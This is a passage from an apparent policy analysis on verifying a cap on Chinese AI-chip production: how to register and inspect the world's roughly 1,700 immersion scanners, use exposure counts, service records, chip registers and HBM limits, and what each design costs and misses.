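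Dylan Patel gave a shorter forecast in March 2026, predicting that China would have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed a trial 7nm line using only domestic equipment as a target for the five-year plan ending in 2030. The AI Futures Project thinks that timeline would put large-scale use in the early 2030s. The forecasts are closer than they look, because a scanner can be fully domestic several years before factories rely on it for mass production.

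The size of the speed-up matters less than the number of scanners China would lose in the meantime. Suppose that without a ban China would buy 45 immersion scanners a year, half its 2024 total, from 2027 until its own became competitive in 2035, for a total of 360. If a ban brought the competitive Chinese scanner forward to 2032, Chinese makers would have to build 120 a year for three years to catch up, nearly as many as the 131 ASML shipped worldwide in 2025. On these numbers, a ban would leave China with fewer scanners until the mid-2030s, even if ASML is right about the speed-up. After that, China could expand its fleet without buying from ASML, and the Dutch and American governments would have lost their influence over that expansion.

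### What would change if China had signed

Chinese companies, often with their government's support, were evading rules that foreign governments had imposed. Under an agreement that China had signed, its government would have to report what its factories contained, and inspectors could watch both ends of a wafer bridge. A limit on the country's whole fleet would also make it pointless to buy scanners through shell companies. The evasion of export controls is therefore weak evidence of how often China would cheat on its own commitments, though it does show how easily China could do so.

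ASML's objection would also be much weaker if the agreement counted Chinese scanners, because building more of them would not entitle China to make more chips. China might still develop its own scanners as insurance in case the agreement collapsed, and it would have a strong reason to do so if the cap counted only ASML's machines. The Dutch complaint about American overreach would disappear if the Netherlands joined as a party in its own right, though ASML would still lose sales.

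Dividing immersion scanners by use would still be a problem under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty lets members trade ordinary equipment freely, so it would recreate the weakness of the 2023 US rule. An overlay limit would again encourage buyers to choose models that fall just outside it and upgrade them later. The Dutch resolution condition, without the overlay condition, would cover every current immersion scanner and no dry ones.

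Stockpiling could be worse under a cap than under export controls. Governments would probably take much longer than 150 days to negotiate a cap, and chipmakers in every country would have a reason to buy scanners before it took effect. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by basing each country's allowance on the machines it owned at some earlier date. They could also limit exposures instead of machines, which would make extra scanners worthless, but this would work only if inspectors could count the exposures.

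## Could the world's immersion scanners be registered and monitored?

There are probably about 1,700 immersion scanners in the world, roughly six times the number of EUV scanners. That is a manageable number, because four visits a year to every factory that has one would take about a quarter of the fieldwork that nuclear inspectors already do. Monitoring what the scanners print is much harder, because the same machine can make 28nm chips, memory or 7nm AI chips. Limiting AI chips would therefore require exposure records or factory inspections as well as a register.

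### Adding up the sales

ASML's published yearly sales give a rough total. By early 2010, ASML had shipped more than 180 immersion scanners. It sold 129 in 2024 and 131 in 2025. If it averaged 80 a year in between, it had sold about 1,540 by the end of 2025. An average of 60 would give about 1,270, and an average of 100 would give about 1,820.

Nikon now sells almost no immersion scanners. It sold 11 in the year to March 2024 and three in the following year, including refurbished machines, according to its *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Year ended March 31, 2025* (2025). It sold none from April to December 2025, according to its *Consolidated Financial and Business Data for the Third Quarter* (2026). But many of its older machines are presumably still running. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent. If ASML had always had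 that share, Nikon would have sold about 170 machines, and the two companies together about 1,700. Nikon's share was larger before the 2010s, so the real total could be higher.

Adding up ASML's yearly sales counts some machines twice, because the totals in its *Financial performance* include used systems that ASML resold. ASML (2026) reports reselling 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025. Even if all of these were immersion scanners, the count would be only 65 machines too high for those two years. Owners have also scrapped some machines, but probably not many. The oldest immersion scanners are only about 20 years old, and ASML's maintenance can keep a machine running for up to 30 years, according to *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

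China has about a fifth of the total. @lithos_graphein, an engineer with 30 years' experience in lithography, estimates in *Lithography War* (2026) that 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are in operation there. Sales data make this plausible. Chinese buyers acquired about 90 immersion scanners in 2024. In 2025 they bought 33 percent of ASML's machines of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. If they bought the same share of immersion scanners, that would be 43, and the other 217 of the 350 would date from before 2024. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also have factories in China, so Chinese companies may control fewer than 350.

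Some reported figures are much larger. ASML has about 1,400 machines of all kinds in China, which fits the estimate of 350 if a quarter of them are immersion scanners. Immersion scanners made up 34 percent of ASML's DUV sales in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, but their share should be lower in a fleet that includes many older dry scanners. A claim that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. An ASML representative told Tom's Hardware that 600 was the company's target for yearly production capacity worldwide (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*, 2023).

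### How much work would inspections take?

The workload depends more on the number of factories than on the number of scanners, because inspectors can check a whole cleanroom in one visit. If the average factory has 11 or 12 immersion scanners, there are about 150 factories to visit. The table assumes three inspectors spend two days on each visit. For comparison, it includes approximate figures for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear material, and for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) before the pandemic.

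| Scheme | Visits a year | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| One visit a year to each of 150 factories | 150 | 900 |
| Four visits a year to each | 600 | 3,600 |
| Two inspectors always present at 40 advanced factories | Continuous | 29,200 |
| IAEA, all nuclear inspections | 3,000 | 14,000 |
| OPCW, chemical industry only | 240 | – |

The IAEA spends around €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards, or about €11,000 for each day in the field, including laboratories and head office. At that rate, four visits a year to every factory would cost about €40 million, less than the price of one new immersion scanner. Permanent inspectors at 40 factories would cost about €310 million. By comparison, ASML's customers paid it €8.2 billion for service and upgrades in 2025.

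The first year would take more work because inspectors would have to match about 1,700 serial numbers from the makers' sales records with machines on factory floors, then trace the ones that had been resold. Nikon sold 25 refurbished chip lithography machines of all types in the two years to March 2025, and independent dealers sell others.

A register with a few gaps could be good enough to enforce a slowdown but not a ban. Suppose a country hides one scanner that makes 1.3 million exposures a year. If each 7nm wafer needs 60 exposures, the scanner could process about 21,700 wafers a year. Used for Ascend 950 dies at a 40 percent yield, those wafers would supply about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Three hidden scanners could supply more AI compute than all of Huawei's 2026 chips, and a register that omitted 1 percent of the world's scanners would leave 17 unaccounted for.

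A hidden scanner cannot make chips without a whole factory around it, and a secret factory would be much easier to find than a scanner in a warehouse. A cheater would more likely use declared scanners in a declared factory for an undeclared purpose.

### What ASML already knows about its machines

ASML's business records already contain much of the information a register would need. According to ASML's *2022 Annual Report based on US GAAP*, the company tests most of its systems before shipping them and tests each one again after installing it at the customer's site. ASML therefore knows where nearly every scanner was first installed. New machines come with a 12-month warranty, and afterwards customers can buy contracts that range from full service to a supply of spare parts.

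ASML also has some idea of how heavily customers use its scanners. It attributed part of the growth in its 2025 service revenue to certain customers using their scanners more. The price of some of its service contracts depends on the machine's performance, so ASML and the customer must already agree on how to measure that performance. An inspectorate could ask for the same measurements.

The scanners' size also makes them easier to monitor. Moving one requires heavy transport and a cleanroom at the new site, and engineers then have to set up the machine again to restore its accuracy. Those engineers don't have to work for ASML, which treats installation as a separate service in its accounts partly because a customer or third party could do it. So a seal on the machine's frame, or a sensor that detects movement, would be more reliable than waiting for ASML to notice that a machine had gone.

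ASML's records won't be enough, because future scanners may come from other makers. Nikon wants to return to the market, and van Gerven (2026) reports in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* that its chief executive told Nikkei that orders from major chipmakers were close. Chinese makers plan to deliver a few machines a year. Nikon and the Chinese makers would have to report every sale, and inspectors would have to visit the Chinese assembly halls, because China could otherwise build scanners that no foreign company had a record of.

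### One exposure looks like another

An inspector who watched one exposure would learn almost nothing about the product, because a scanner prints about the same 80 nm pitch for a 28nm chip as for the starting lines of a 7nm chip. The 7nm process differs in later steps, when other machines add spacers and the wafer returns to the scanner for the exposures that cut the lines.

The number of exposures per wafer is much more informative. Suppose a factory declares that it starts 40,000 28nm wafers a month, each with 10 immersion exposures (an assumed number). Its scanners should make 400,000 exposures a month. If their records show 700,000, the extra 300,000 would be enough for 5,000 wafers a month at 7nm. Those wafers could supply about 860,000 H100-equivalents a year, almost as much computing power as all of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026.

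Some of the extra exposures would have innocent explanations. Engineers strip and reprint wafers when an exposure goes wrong, run tests, and change the product mix from month to month. Memory factories would be harder to check, because DRAM makers such as CXMT also use multipatterning. A DRAM factory with many exposures per wafer may be making what it declared. Inspectors would therefore need a separate baseline for each factory and product.

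Small errors in exposure counts add up across a large fleet. If China's 350 scanners each made 1.3 million exposures a year, the total would be 455 million. An uncertainty of 5 percent would be about 23 million exposures a year, enough to make 32,000 wafers a month at 7nm, or half of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2026. Exposure counts could limit total production very effectively, but they could not rule out a modest amount of secret production.

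### Should ASML keep servicing scanners in China?

Current rules allow ASML to maintain older immersion scanners in China, but it may not improve their overlay or raise their throughput by more than 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The original MATCH Act bill would have ended servicing at five Chinese companies, including SMIC and CXMT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. The Senate version still bans servicing, @lithos_graphein wrote in late November. Dutch media reported in August that Washington was also preparing to press the Netherlands directly for a near-total ban on sales and servicing, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

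Supporters of cutting off servicing want to shrink China's existing fleet. The American Enterprise Institute warns that with continued servicing, this fleet could run indefinitely and undermine every other restriction. It proposes ending servicing for any machine above certain technical thresholds, whoever owns it, so that unlisted companies could not keep advanced machines running. CNAS expects a cut-off to degrade the fleet significantly within a year. It adds that China's few top lithography engineers would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones.

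The evidence for such a rapid decline is thin. CNAS relies on one expert's statement that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, and the American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval. Neither gives a failure rate, and a missed visit does not necessarily stop a machine. Some ASML customers buy only parts or limited labour, which suggests they do part of the work themselves. Chinese factories could also take parts from some scanners to keep others running. A fleet of 350 might shrink quickly to 250 and then more slowly.

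@lithos_graphein thinks a cut-off would be a disaster for the West. Once ASML left, the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna would be free to service the machines and take them apart. The engineer thinks the data the scanners generate is even more valuable. Factories cannot see this data, but ASML uses it to improve each new model. A Chinese toolmaker with access to it could learn how to build the scanners that export controls now keep out, which would make the controls irrelevant.

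This argument is strongest on the data, because a toolmaker can learn more from years of measurements on working machines than from a dismantled lens. It is weaker on the hardware, because the scanners are already in China and Chinese engineers have reportedly used parts from old ASML machines in their EUV prototype. Ending the service contracts would mainly remove a reason for factories to keep their machines intact. The engineer also doesn't explain how a Chinese company would get data that ASML hides from the machine's owner, though anyone with unlimited time and physical access would have a good chance of getting it.

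The two sides are partly talking about different periods. A cut-off could reduce China's chip output within a year or two and still help it build better scanners several years later. A government that expects decisive AI progress very soon would care more about the early drop in output. @lithos_graphein rejects that urgency and expects the chips China can make today to become obsolete.

A register would clearly work better if servicing continued. At two visits a year to each machine, ASML's engineers would see China's 350 immersion scanners about 700 times a year. If Nikon's engineers did the same, the two companies would make about 3,400 visits a year worldwide, more than the IAEA makes. Each service report could confirm a machine's serial number, location, condition and upgrades, so inspectors would only need to check a sample.

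After a cut-off, ASML would stop learning where the machines were and what condition they were in. Factories would strip some for parts, making the number of remaining scanners unclear. A register could deal with this by listing projection lenses, which are among the hardest parts to replace, instead of complete machines. But inspectors would have to do all the checking themselves, in a country that had just lost access to spare parts and had little reason to cooperate.

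Governments could also use continued servicing to enforce the register, by allowing ASML to service only registered machines with working counters. A factory that broke the rules would risk losing service for all its scanners. Governments that had already ended all servicing could still offer to restore it, but that offer would become less valuable as Chinese engineers learned to do the work.

Relying on ASML is risky because the company earns money from the factories its engineers would report on, and it would be slow to accuse a large customer. China might also regard the engineers as spies for a foreign government. An agreement could reduce both problems by requiring the engineers to send their reports directly to an international inspectorate, and by giving Chinese inspectors the same reports on scanners in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

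### Four possible registers

The table compares four designs. The costs are based on the IAEA's rate and the same number of inspectors per visit as before. The last row is also based on an assumed cost of €100,000 per scanner for a sealed counter.

| What the register covers | Size | Rough cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every immersion scanner | 1,700 machines | €40 million a year | Doesn't reveal what the machines print |
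| Scanners above an overlay threshold | Fewer machines, in nearly as many factories | Almost the same | Owners can upgrade exempt machines |
| Factories able to run SAQP | Perhaps 40 factories, visited monthly | €30 million a year | Other factories can convert |
| Exposures, from machine logs | 1,700 machines | €170 million once, plus inspections | Tampering, and normal variation in use |

Registering every immersion scanner is the clearest rule. An inspector can tell an immersion scanner from a dry one by its model number, and no upgrade turns one into the other. But most of the owners have nothing to do with AI. Makers of car chips, camera sensors and ordinary memory would have to open their factories to inspectors, and their governments would have to agree.

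An overlay threshold would exempt some immersion scanners from the register. The American Enterprise Institute favours export rules based on measurable properties such as overlay and aperture, because they don't depend on what a buyer declares. Such rules work better for export checks than for a register, which has to stay accurate for years. EEJournal reported that when ASML introduced the NXT:1980Di, it announced that owners could upgrade every NXT:1970Ci to the same performance without moving it. Inspectors would have to keep checking the exempt machines for upgrades, which would take almost as much work as registering them.

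Inspectors could cover the most important factories by focusing on those that can run self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), but deciding which factories qualify is difficult. SMIC's N+2 process could have made all its metal layers with double patterning, so a test based on SAQP in those layers would miss a process that already makes AI chips. A test based on any spacer patterning would include much of the memory industry. Neither a factory's equipment nor its declared process is a reliable guide, since Huali is preparing a 7nm line in a factory that it lists as making 28nm and 22nm chips. Inspectors would need to review the list of factories at least once a year.

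Of the four designs, only exposure limits restrict use directly, so owners would get no extra output from faster or stockpiled machines. Scanners already record their own exposures, but the owner controls the building and might alter the records. Altering them would be harder if ASML hides some of the machine data from owners, as @lithos_graphein says. However, China would be unlikely to accept records that only a Dutch company could read.

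A second counter, sealed and mounted on the scanner's laser, would make tampering harder. The laser fires in pulses, and each wafer takes a fairly predictable number of them, so the pulse count should agree with the scanner's log. Both should also agree with the factory's photoresist purchases. Anyone hiding exposures would have to falsify all three records consistently. ASML's subsidiary Cymer already supplies many of the lasers.

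Chipmakers would worry about revealing trade secrets, because detailed logs show which masks a factory uses and how it divides its layers. A counter that reports only a monthly total would reveal far less. If the total looked wrong, inspectors could ask for details under rules agreed in advance.

These designs can also be combined. A register of every machine, with sealed counters and only one visit a year to most factories, would cost about €10 million a year once the counters were installed. The inspectorate could then spend most of its effort on the few dozen factories with the most exposures per wafer.

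### Inspecting the factories

Factory inspectors could see the chips being made, which scanner inspectors can't. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size in Huawei's Ascend 950, but about 450 phone processors of 140 mm², a difference inspectors could easily see with the naked eye. If they took away a few finished dies and cut them open, as Ahmad and Wagner did with the Kirin 9030, they could see under a microscope whether the finest wires had a pitch of 40 nm or 90 nm.

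Production is also slow enough to inspect. A 7nm wafer with 83 masks spends about four months in the factory, so inspectors visiting monthly would have about four chances to see it. A factory could hide a few wafers during a visit, but one making 5,000 a month would have about 20,000 in progress at any time, in machines and storage racks all over the cleanroom.

A chipmaker could try to disguise AI processors by building them from many phone-sized dies. Inspectors would then have to compare the dies with the designs the factory declared, which requires more expertise and more access to trade secrets. Small dies also complicate final assembly, which happens in a packaging plant that inspectors could visit too.

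Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this kind of monitoring in their draft treaty, which calls for checks on facilities "potentially producing" AI chips. A scanner register would help define that phrase. A factory cannot produce AI chips without scanners that can print fine patterns, and any factory with immersion scanners could potentially produce them. The register would also give inspectors a list of factories to visit, and the visits would establish whether each one was making AI chips.

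The main obstacle is access to the factories. SMIC will not want foreign inspectors to see how it makes chips under export controls, and TSMC will not want Chinese inspectors in its most advanced factories. Neutral inspectors and sealed samples would reduce the risk, but a few people would still need the expertise to interpret what they saw, and most people with that expertise have worked for one of the companies involved.

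### Tracking the finished chips

Governments could try to count AI chips directly, since these are the product a cap is meant to limit. Huawei and Nvidia together will make about 7.4 million in 2026, far too many for inspectors to examine one by one, but the packaging plants could register each chip's serial number before shipping it. Scher and colleagues would also require owners to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s at a declared site, where inspectors could check the chips against the register.

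A chip register can detect the diversion of registered chips, but it misses chips that nobody declares. Chips are also far easier to smuggle than scanners. A truck could carry thousands across a border, and once installed in an ordinary data centre, they would be hard to tell from legal chips.

Inspectors could look for undeclared chips by comparing a factory's wafers with its chip output, as nuclear inspectors compare the material entering and leaving a plant. But the factory could hide chips by understating its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose it starts 10,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies a month and claims a yield of 30 percent when the real figure is 40 percent. It could divert 143,000 working dies a month, enough for about 430,000 H100-equivalents a year. Outsiders' estimates of SMIC's 7nm yield run from 20 to 70 percent, so inspectors could not use them to show that the claim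 was false. They would have to watch the dies being tested and the failed ones being destroyed.

Chip tracking and scanner monitoring cover each other's gaps fairly well. The exposure count gives an upper limit on the number of wafers, and the chip register shows where the declared chips went. If the two differed greatly, inspectors would know which factory to visit next.

### Limiting memory instead

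High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be better to count than scanners in some ways. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all of it, and CXMT is just starting to make it. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips and similar processors, so a limit would affect few legitimate users and would have little effect on makers of phones, cars and ordinary computers.

It would also limit China's output of HBM, where China is already weakest. Without stockpiled, smuggled or domestic HBM, China could not build the Ascend 910C or 950DT, which account for 57 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

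The other 43 percent comes from the Ascend 950PR, which uses slower memory. An HBM limit would not cover that chip, and it would encourage designers to make more chips like it. Engineers might use such chips for some kinds of training. Extending the limit to all fast memory would bring back the problem of legitimate uses, because phones and laptops need it too.

HBM is also small and valuable, so it is easy to smuggle. And because CXMT relies on immersion scanners, inspectors estimating how much HBM China could make would end up counting the scanners in memory factories too.
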